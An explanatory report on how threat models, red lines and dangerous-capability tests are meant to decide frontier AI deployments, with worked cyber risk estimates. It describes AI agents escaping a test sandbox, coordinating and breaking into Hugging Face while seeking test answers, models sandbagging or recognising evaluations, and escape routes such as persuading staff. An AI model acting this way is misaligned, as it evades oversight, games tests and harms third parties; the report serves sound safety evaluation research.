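# Threat modelling, red lines and the quality of dangerous-capability tests for AI

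## How a test result is meant to decide a deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write, program, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these skills would also help an attacker. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause or substantially assist severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a person through the production of a biological weapon. Developers rarely build these capabilities on purpose. Many emerge as a by-product of general progress and surprise the developers, so models have to be tested for them.

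Developers and government institutes use capability tests to measure what a model can do. They run these tests mainly before deployment, when the model first becomes available to users or other software firms, and the results help determine whether it is released and with what protections. Other tests measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as lying or straying beyond its task. A bad propensity result can also delay a release. The argument from capability is simpler, because a model that cannot cause a given harm will not cause it, whatever its tendencies.

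### What the tests look like, and who runs them

The simplest test is a set of questions. Testers might describe a laboratory procedure that went wrong, ask the model for the cause, and compare its answers over a few hundred such cases with those of trained scientists. Question sets are cheap and quick to mark, but they measure only knowledge, and an attacker also has to carry out practical tasks.

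Agent tasks come closer to that. Testers connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a command line, give it a goal, and let it take as many steps as it needs. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard form in cybersecurity, the capture-the-flag exercise. Someone hides a random string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to find it by hacking. A program can mark the exercise by checking whether the model produced the string. The exercise is a proxy task, which means a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one that nobody can test directly.

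In expert red-teaming, specialists manually try to get a model to give harmful help. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning among their methods, and notes that a model may answer properly at first and give harmful help only after a user has slowly shifted the context. A fixed list of questions would miss this kind of failure. Red-teaming often tests a model's safeguards as much as its abilities, and its results depend heavily on who does the testing.

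The most direct evidence comes from studies with human participants that measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. Researchers give one group the model and another group only existing tools, such as internet search, then compare their results. Goemans and colleagues call such studies expensive and hard to do well, partly because volunteers may lack the skills and determination of a real attacker.

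AI companies do much of this testing themselves. One practical reason, according to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), is that a developer's own staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. Independent evaluators bring other expertise, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an uneven balance of power between them and the companies they assess, and possible conflicts of interest. Governments also test models, and their best-known testers are at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023. It belongs to an international network that also includes institutes in the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

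The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The following month, The Indian Express reported that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

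If a test result is reassuring, the developer can go ahead with the release. After a worrying result, the developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, give the full version only to selected users, or wait. It can also stop internal work on the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until it could meet stricter security controls. Internal tests had suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public.

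### The argument in five premises

A developer who releases a model because it scored low on a test relies on an argument, often without stating it. Goemans and colleagues wrote out this argument for cyberattacks as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. The cyberattack safety case is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it could not do the harm even with every safeguard removed.

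Any argument of this kind needs a threat model, a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would make a difference. It also needs a line, here the level of capability at which safeguards or restrictions become due. In its shortest form it runs:

1. The threat model covers the pathways that matter, a pathway being the sequence of steps from an actor's starting point to the harm.
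2. The line is in the right place, and those it binds accept it.
3. The test measures the capability that the pathway needs.
4. Repeating the test would give the same result.
5. The model showed its full ability.

So a result below the line justifies deployment without extra safeguards.

In an invented case, a company worries that a person without technical training could use its new model to break into the control network of a water utility. It sets its red line at the skill of a cybersecurity trainee, collects 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and finds that trainees solve 20 of them on average. The company makes 20 the cut score, the score at which it will treat the model as having reached the line. The model solves 12, so the company releases it as it is.

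The decision can be wrong if one premise fails, even when the other four hold. The company may have considered only intruders who hunt for software flaws, while fraudsters use the model to write convincing messages to the utility's staff and collect their passwords. The score of 12 would be accurate but irrelevant to that attack. Or the company may have considered the right pathway but set the line too high, because many small utilities never changed the factory passwords on their equipment and someone with much less skill than a trainee can get in. A line can also fail because nobody feels bound by it. For example, the engineers might first set the cut score at 10, to leave a margin, and the managers might raise it to 20 after seeing the 12, so a model that would have failed passes.

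The exercises may be at fault instead. Each one guarantees that a flag exists and ends when the model finds it, but the real break-in takes weeks of moving unnoticed through old industrial equipment, which this model is good at. Or the 12 may have come from a single run, and four more runs under the same conditions would give 19, 23, 15 and 22. Or the testers may have allowed one attempt per exercise and no tools. A month after release, a hobbyist connects the model to ordinary hacking software and lets it try each exercise fifty times, and it solves 31. The 12 would also be misleading if the model had recognised the exercises as a test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

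None of these mishaps proves that the model is dangerous, but any one of them removes the company's reason for thinking it safe. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. If a company is 90 per cent confident of each of the five premises, and the premises are independent, it can be only 59 per cent confident that all five hold (0.9 to the fifth power). Independence is doubtful, since the same team may have written the threat model and picked the tests under the same deadline. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent.

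Goemans and colleagues list weak points in their own template that give reason to doubt each step. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a company's threat model may have gaps that the company cannot see. Evaluators under commercial pressure may favour tasks on which the model does badly. A hostile state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities and, by training the model on it, get more out of the model than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues leave it to others to decide where the line belongs, since that depends on how the benefits of AI weigh against its risks.

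The inability argument also holds only for a limited time. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard form of it, which includes the premise that the model will stay incapable throughout deployment, even as it learns or people modify it. Developers try to gain time by setting the threshold early. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, the speaker explains that the tests should give warning some time before a capability becomes exploitable, so that safeguards can be ready.

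Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that the law should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that their threat modelling is complete, their proxy tasks are valid and their elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full ability) is adequate. They add that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well.

Outside reviewers have since examined an actual safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued from test results that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers do not share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the reviewers' three counter-cases. In one, they argue that the tests do not justify the claim, because the tests measured behaviour on particular tasks while the claim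 was that the model lacked an internal capability, and because it was unclear what tools and accumulated context the model would have once deployed. A counter-case is meant to attack the safety case, so it is not a verdict on the model. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, the reviewers also argue more generally that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes decision about a system whose inner workings remain opaque.

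### From a proposal to a research programme

When Shevlane and colleagues published their paper in May 2023, researchers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and other research groups, wanted to also test for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber offence to a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals.

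The paper acknowledged that nobody can anticipate every pathway to harm and that models sometimes have abilities that go unnoticed for months. GPT-3, for example, had been in use for a long time before researchers found that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. The paper also warned that people could trust test results too much and that the tests themselves could do damage. Such damage later occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), and by October it could resume most of its testing.

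In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, called for a "science of evals" (evaluations). Companies had already tied major decisions to test results in their policies, and laws might do the same, yet a change as small as the brackets around the answer options could shift a model's score by several percentage points. Apollo wanted researchers to establish whether a test measures the right quantity and how far its results can be trusted. It cited aviation as a field that had matured from experiment to formal standards. The comparison is limited because an aircraft maker has to show that a plane flies safely under known conditions, while a tester vouching for a model has to show that nobody, with any prompt or tool, can get it to cross the red line.

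### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a non-binding research agenda that sets out what a broad group of specialists thinks is still missing. It appeared in July 2026, after a meeting that Singapore organised in May. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and several government institutes, all writing as individuals.

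How a test result should decide a deployment has become an urgent question because several developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a high level of biological or cyber risk. For such models, developers can no longer rely on the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that once models crossed the thresholds, developers would have to argue instead that the capability will not lead to unacceptable harm.

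The Singapore Consensus calls for better ways to anticipate how attackers might use AI, harder cyber tests that reflect those uses, and uplift studies in biology. It also calls for agreed risk thresholds, which are levels of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which a risk is unacceptable. Its contributors think competitors can share these thresholds in their own interest, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety.

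For loss of control, where AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, the document calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines". A red line is a limit that those bound by it agree must never be crossed, and it is operationalizable if someone can check whether a system has crossed it. Researchers have begun to measure possible precursors, such as whether a model can replicate itself or resists shutdown. The document cautions that these results concern single components and do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

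Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gets particular attention because it has already made some results unreliable. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked very often that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Researchers are studying remedies that include removing the cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour while the test runs. It is not known how well future models will recognise a carefully designed test.

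Even without that problem, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The contributors state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, which weakens the case for any release that rests on a low score alone. They want test reports to record the version of the system, the tools it had, the elicitation methods used and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. They also want secure facilities for outside testers, ideally "double-blind", so that the tester cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see which tests the tester runs. Engineers know how to build much of this, but developers have put only part of it into practice.

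## What a threat model is and how one is built

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and how. Developers need one before they choose a test, because a test is useful only if some pathway to harm depends on the ability it measures.

A threat model is easy to confuse with a hazard, a scenario or a risk estimate. A hazard is anything that could do harm, such as an AI model with some hacking skill. A scenario is one way the harm could happen, such as an untrained person using that AI model's help to reach a water utility's pumps through an unchanged default password. A threat model covers many scenarios. For the utility, it would list the kinds of intruder, the ways each could get in, and the points at which the AI model's help could decide the outcome. A risk estimate then adds probabilities and expected harm.

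Engineers and security specialists mapped out how harm could occur long before AI became a concern. In safety engineering, a fault tree starts from an accident, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An attack tree applies the same idea to a deliberate opponent, with the attacker's goal at the root and the alternative ways of reaching it as branches. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order, so that defenders can see where to interrupt it. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. Many security teams use it alongside MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use.

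### Seven steps, worked through on a cyberattack

Google DeepMind has published a detailed example for cyberattacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses records of real attacks to develop a set of tests. The paper describes its method in four stages, but its data cover most of the seven steps that a threat model needs. The example used here is a ransomware attack on a hospital system, in which criminals encrypt the files and demand money to unlock them.

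The builder first names the harm and its severity. "A serious cyberattack" is too vague, because a defaced website and a month of cancelled operations need different tests. For their study of costs, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 13 attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, significant economic damage or state-level espionage. One was the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. They caution that severity is partly a matter of judgement. Companies may overstate their losses, since some of the missing revenue only moves elsewhere, while damage further along the supply chain is easy to underestimate.

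The next step is to describe the actors and their resources, meaning their skill, money, time and access. A model might help a beginner attempt an attack that used to be too difficult, which the DeepMind team calls capability uplift. Or it might help an experienced gang attack fifty hospitals in the time it once needed for one, which the team calls throughput uplift. To see how attackers already use AI, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts from the files of Google's Threat Intelligence Group. People had asked for help with researching a target's staff, writing malicious scripts and making fraudulent emails more persuasive. Part of the data came from hacking groups that Google already knew about and that had used its Gemini models, so that part leaves out any attackers Google hadn't noticed.

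The builder then divides the pathway into steps. The hospital attack follows Lockheed Martin's stages. The criminals study the hospital's staff and computers (reconnaissance), prepare the malicious software (weaponization), get it to an employee (delivery), use a flaw to run it (exploitation), make sure it survives a restart (installation), control it from outside (command and control) and encrypt the files (actions on objectives). Other attacks depend on different stages, so the team drew up seven typical chains. They include phishing, malware, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, and zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker does not know about. The team chose chains that are common and severe and that AI seemed likely to make easier.

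The fourth step is to find the bottlenecks, the steps that most limit success and where help would therefore raise the risk most. Ten of Google's offensive-security experts each assessed two of the 13 past attacks. For every phase, they estimated how many working days and how much money a colleague of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

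| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

In an attack with these average proportions, a model that halved the cost of weaponization would save the attacker 18 per cent of the total, while one that made installation free would save 3 per cent. The figures are rough, since only one or two experts estimated each attack, and one case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020, raised the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000. Cost is also an imperfect guide to what stops an attacker. A phase that takes a Google expert one afternoon may be impossible for a beginner, so the bottleneck in a threat model about beginners could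 be a different phase.

For biological misuse, developers can outline a similar chain, from gathering knowledge and materials to production and release. There are too few past cases to estimate the cost of each phase, so developers rely largely on expert judgement to decide which phase is the bottleneck.

The builder then has to ask what the model adds to the tools the actor already has. Anyone can look up a published software flaw with a search engine, so a model that does the same adds little. Rodriguez and colleagues see the main danger in models sharply reducing the time, skill and money needed for phases of an attack that used to take rare skill or months of work. They propose tracking this much as statisticians track inflation, by re-estimating the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve. Their paper reports how many exercises a model solved and maps the phases where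 costs might fall, but it gives no figure for the days or dollars saved. An uplift trial would more directly measure what the model adds.

The builder uses the bottlenecks to decide which capability to test. The DeepMind team picked 50 unpublished capture-the-flag exercises from the company Pattern Labs to match those bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 11. It solved 40 per cent of the exercises in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30 per cent in malware development, 11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6 per cent in exploiting flaws.

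The researchers concluded that models of that time would mostly make attackers faster rather than give them new abilities, and that existing tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected areas such as evasion, where AI showed more promise. The evidence for that comparison is thin. The percentages are consistent with 6 of 15 exercises solved, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, so one more success would have doubled either of the two low scores.

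Finally, the builder records the assumptions, so that other people can challenge them and later evidence can overturn them. Rodriguez and colleagues do not list theirs, but their method assumes that future attacks will resemble those of 2010 to 2023, that an exercise with a hidden flag is a fair stand-in for a phase of a real attack, and that the resources a human attacker needs for each phase indicate where AI would help most. The team does expect attackers to adapt. Once AI sharply reduces the resources needed for the most demanding phase, another phase becomes the bottleneck and someone has to redo the analysis.

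### When the AI system is the actor

The seven steps also apply to loss of control, with changes. The actor is the AI system itself, and its resources are the tools, permissions and computing power that people have given it. The builder asks which safeguards the system would have to get past, rather than what the model adds to an attacker's existing tools, because there is no human attacker. Past cases have only recently begun to appear, so builders have to work out the pathway through argument and experiment.

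Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests give the least assurance here. Developers treat failure at a proxy task as a sign that the model could not do the dangerous thing either. That inference is sound only if every route to the harm requires the ability that the proxy task measures. Suppose testers expect an AI system to escape from a company's servers by hacking, so they test its hacking ability. A system that fails the test might still escape by persuading an employee to copy its files, or by using access that someone gave it by mistake.

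Barnett and Thiergart think developers could in principle justify the inference for misuse by people, but the evaluators would have to know every route an attacker could find, which is difficult when the attacker may be a state. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because a system may notice routes that no human thought of. An incomplete threat model and a weak proxy task are then the same problem, since nobody designs a test for a route that is missing from the threat model.

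This objection applies more to claims of proof than to the tests themselves. A model that fails a task needed for most of the known routes is probably less dangerous than one that passes. Barnett and Thiergart would keep such tests even where developers cannot justify the assumptions behind them.

One reply is to test abilities that many routes have in common. A system that cannot plan ahead or work out its situation would struggle on almost any route, foreseen or not. Google DeepMind took this approach when it tested for stealth and situational awareness in its safety case on scheming. The approach works as long as models fail the tests. Customers also want some of the shared abilities, such as planning, so developers keep improving them.

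Developers can also test for early-warning capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and stop or add safeguards when they find them. For example, Barnett and Thiergart say a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can hide a back door in complicated code. They doubt that the order is this dependable in general, because the warning capability and the dangerous one may have a common cause and appear together. Even if the warning comes first, nobody can yet predict how much more training it would take to reach the dangerous capability, so developers can't tell how often they need to test.

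With regular revision, the developer assumes the threat model is incomplete and updates it after incidents, red-team findings and new models, as Rodriguez and colleagues plan to do with their attack chains. This is a reasonable way to learn in cybersecurity, because attacks are frequent and victims usually recover. With loss of control, however, the first incident to learn from could do very serious harm. None of these replies provides the justified claim of safety that Barnett and Thiergart demand, though each makes an unpleasant surprise less likely.

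### What developers commit to in writing

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI assessed how far developers promise to do this kind of work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), they rated the documents in which 12 companies set out how they will manage severe risks, using 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covers risk modelling, their term for working out how a risk turns into harm.

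A company earns 40 per cent of the risk-modelling score by modelling every type of risk it tracks and publishing the models without the dangerous details. Another 40 per cent is for method, where full marks require a structured technique, such as a fault tree, that breaks each pathway into measurable steps. The company must also feed red-team findings back into its models and prioritise the most severe and probable risks. The remaining 20 per cent is for review by independent experts.

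Meta came first with 41 per cent, followed by xAI with 31, Anthropic with 29 and OpenAI with 18. The other eight companies scored 15 per cent or less, with Magic and Naver at 4. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 49 per cent. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for defining their method.

Meta's framework earned the higher marks because it names an outcome, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended company network, and describes how that might happen. It also gives an example of a capability that would make the outcome possible, such as solving complex capture-the-flag exercises as well as a professional can. This is specific enough for a tester to work from. But neither Meta nor any other company published scores for how probable and severe its scenarios are, so outsiders cannot check the priorities.

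Companies scored even lower on searching for unknown risks, the practice that would do most to answer the objection about completeness. Nine companies scored zero and the other three at most 10 per cent. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI had promised in an earlier framework to make a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that safety cases "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models, but changed this to "may be updated" in version 3.0.

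Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, deliberately leaves autonomy and self-replication out of its framework because, in its view, studies of these risks often lack clear threat models. That is a fair description of a young field, but the omission leaves the company with no plan for the risks that are hardest to model.

The ratings measure what companies have promised, and their practice may be better or worse. Google DeepMind scored only 13 per cent for risk modelling, although its own researchers had published the cyber framework nine months earlier. The raters deliberately ignored research papers, because a paper may describe something a company did only once. They also checked whether a commitment existed without judging the quality of the process behind it. The report discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, one of the rated companies, write its framework. The scores also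 predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

### When the test itself causes the harm

DeepMind's cyber threat model mainly covers people who use AI to attack someone else. In July 2026, however, harm came from a test in which OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI found that they had been trying to cheat on the test by looking for the solutions.

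OpenAI's threat models had partly covered the testing. According to its technical report, the company had designed the test environment to prevent unauthorised network traffic and to track what a model did online, so it had considered that a model might go beyond what it was allowed to do. It had weighed security against usefulness based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI describes the coordination between agents in separate test runs as unexpected.

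OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran without the protections that customers' versions have, because those protections would have hidden the models' full ability. But OpenAI had also left these tests out of its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which already covered many training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. The models therefore had the least supervision where testers were trying to bring out their most dangerous skills. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

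The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI considers these tasks a significant reason why the agents turned to forbidden methods. A threat model for testing would have to count unsolvable tasks as a hazard, especially when the model being tested has learned not to give up.

Regular revision might have closed the gap, because OpenAI already had relevant evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber test and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

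Most of what is known about the earlier warnings and the design of the controls comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The incident supports Barnett and Thiergart's point about completeness, since the agents found a route the company had not foreseen. It is less clear what the incident shows about proxy tasks. These models were already strong hackers, so a good test would have flagged them as dangerous. But many of the agents were stuck on exercises that no model had solved, and together they broke into a real company.

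It also casts doubt on the way cyber threat models divide an attack into stages. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs constant human direction, proceeds in a fixed sequence or is limited by what human attackers can attend to and coordinate. A seven-stage chain that measures the effort for each stage in an expert's working days relies on much the same assumptions. Agents that share discoveries can work on several stages at once and combine weaknesses that look minor when a defender assesses them one by one.

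By late August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

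## How a threat model becomes an estimate of risk

A developer who knows where an AI model could help an attacker still needs some idea of how much extra harm that help would cause. Risk analysts estimate this by giving each part of a pathway a number and multiplying:

*expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability that all steps succeed × harm per success*

"Expected" means the average over many years, so an expected value of one success a year could mean none in one year and two in the next. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, borrow this formula from older fields of risk analysis. For misuse by people, they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because an AI model could draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes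 a similar calculation for insuring AI agents, but replaces the number of attempts with the amount of use.

Marginal risk is the difference between the expected harm with the AI model and the expected harm without it. Criminals attacked hospitals long before they had chatbots, so the total harm from such attacks is a poor measure of the harm added by any one release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the difference for each pathway and adds up the results.

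### A worked example

Suppose gangs make 50 ransomware attempts a year on a country's hospitals. To succeed, a gang has to steal a password (probability 0.5), get its malicious software past the hospital's defences (0.2), reach the main servers (0.4) and encrypt the files before anyone intervenes (0.5). All these figures are invented. The product of the four probabilities is 0.02, so an average of one attempt a year succeeds. If each successful attack costs $10 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

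| What the AI model changes | Successes a year | Marginal risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | $0 |
| Second step rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 3 | $20 million |
| Last step rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.2 | $2 million |
| Attempts rise from 50 to 500 | 10 | $90 million |
| Harm per success rises from $10 million to $100 million | 1 | $90 million |

The second step is the bottleneck. Perfect help with it would multiply the number of successes by five, while perfect help with the last step could only double it, because half of the gangs that get that far already succeed.

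The number of attempts and the harm from each success have no such ceiling. An AI model that cannot hack at all might still let a gang write to ten times as many hospitals, or pick out the ones that can pay the largest ransom. A test of hacking skill would miss both effects. Some risk models also leave out changes in the harm per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, for example, holds it fixed in the main calculation and varies it only in side checks.

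The result also depends on what counts as one event, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. If one conversation in ten million leads to serious harm, each conversation looks very safe, but a service with a billion conversations a year would average 100 such cases annually.

For harm that an AI agent causes on its own, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from the chance *h* that any one action is harmful, and gives the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* actions as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 10 per cent over 100 actions and 18 per cent over 200, so the risk depends heavily on how long an agent works without review. Estimating *h* is difficult because harmful actions are rare, their frequency changes as systems change, and an attacker trying to misdirect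 the agent will look for ways to make past figures useless.

### What the multiplication conceals

Multiplying the average success rates of the four steps is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not make success at another more likely. In practice the same gang carries out all four, and a gang that is good at one is usually good at the others.

Suppose that half of the 50 attempts come from skilled gangs, whose success rates are 0.8, 0.36, 0.7 and 0.8, and half from unskilled ones, whose rates are 0.2, 0.04, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, but the expected number of successes is now four a year instead of one. Skilled gangs account for nearly all of them. An analyst who had only the averages would underestimate the harm by a factor of four.

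The usual remedy is to ask for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a gang gets past the defences given that it has already stolen a password. Multiplying these is always valid. In the example they are roughly 0.5, 0.3, 0.68 and 0.8, and multiplying them gives the correct four successes. But estimators have to account for the fact that the gangs that reach the fourth step are not typical, which is hard to do by intuition.

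AI models create a similar link between steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that a model useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for evading detection. If such a model raised each of the four original probabilities by half, no single change would look dramatic, but there would be five successes a year instead of one. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence anyway and that the assumption is "rarely justified". Analysts have a practical reason to assume independence, because the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from ten pairs for five quantities to 45 for ten.

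The three parts of the formula are also linked. A higher chance of success may attract more attackers, an effect that Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge they left out. When a capable attacker deletes logs and obstructs repairs, the largest damage also becomes the hardest to undo.

### Where the numbers come from

To estimate the risk without AI, analysts start from incident data such as police statistics, security companies' reports and case studies. These records are poor because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. As a result, the success rate of a single step in an attack is rarely known. Comparing risk with and without AI becomes harder as AI spreads. Jackson and colleagues expect that it will soon be difficult to find attacks carried out without AI. Databases of software flaws also typically do not record whether AI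 played a part.

Experts fill the gaps through a Delphi study, in which they give estimates individually, discuss each other's reasons, and then estimate again. SaferAI uses a version called the IDEA protocol, in which each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts need not agree, because the researchers combine their final answers mathematically.

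Someone also has to check the starting figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test covered only one reviewer and three false figures.

A Bayesian network then combines the estimates. It is a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the events it influences, with probabilities attached. If an attacker must complete every step, the network multiplies the steps' probabilities. If either of two routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works, which is 0.44 for independent routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.2. A shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, can be added to the diagram with arrows to every step it affects. When new evidence arrives, analysts can update one part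 and recalculate the rest.

Since each input is a range, a computer draws a value from every range, works out the yearly harm, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible answers. The average of these answers depends heavily on the extremes. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average by adding the lower limit, four times the most likely value, and the upper limit, then dividing the total by six. If an expert thinks 20 gangs is the most likely number, with limits of 10 and 150, the average is 40. With the same best guess but an upper limit of 40, the average would be about 22.

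### From a test score to a probability

To include capability tests in the estimate, researchers ask experts what a given test result would mean for a step of the attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in a two-hour online workshop, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The scenario was an attack by a criminal group on a large American company, and the step was developing and deploying malicious software. Forecasters in another study had estimated that the group had a 25 per cent chance of completing this step without AI.

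The test was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, each with the time that the fastest human team needed to solve it. The researchers chose five exercises of increasing difficulty. For each one they asked how likely the group would be to succeed with a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per exercise. Their final estimates were:

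| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The researchers concluded that the models of the time would raise the chance to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. But no expert's final answer on the hardest exercise fell within that second range. Three experts in Group A said 70 or 75 per cent and two in Group B said 38 per cent, which gives an average of 58 per cent. If only this step changed, the expected harm would rise by about half on Group B's figures and nearly triple on Group A's.

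The two groups disagreed about what the test measures. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve such exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while writing real malicious software takes messy work on many connected problems. Murray and colleagues recognise that more exercises of the same kind would not settle this, and they recommend tests that resemble the real step more closely, such as uplift studies.

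The close agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five participants talked in two groups and their estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the exercise was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

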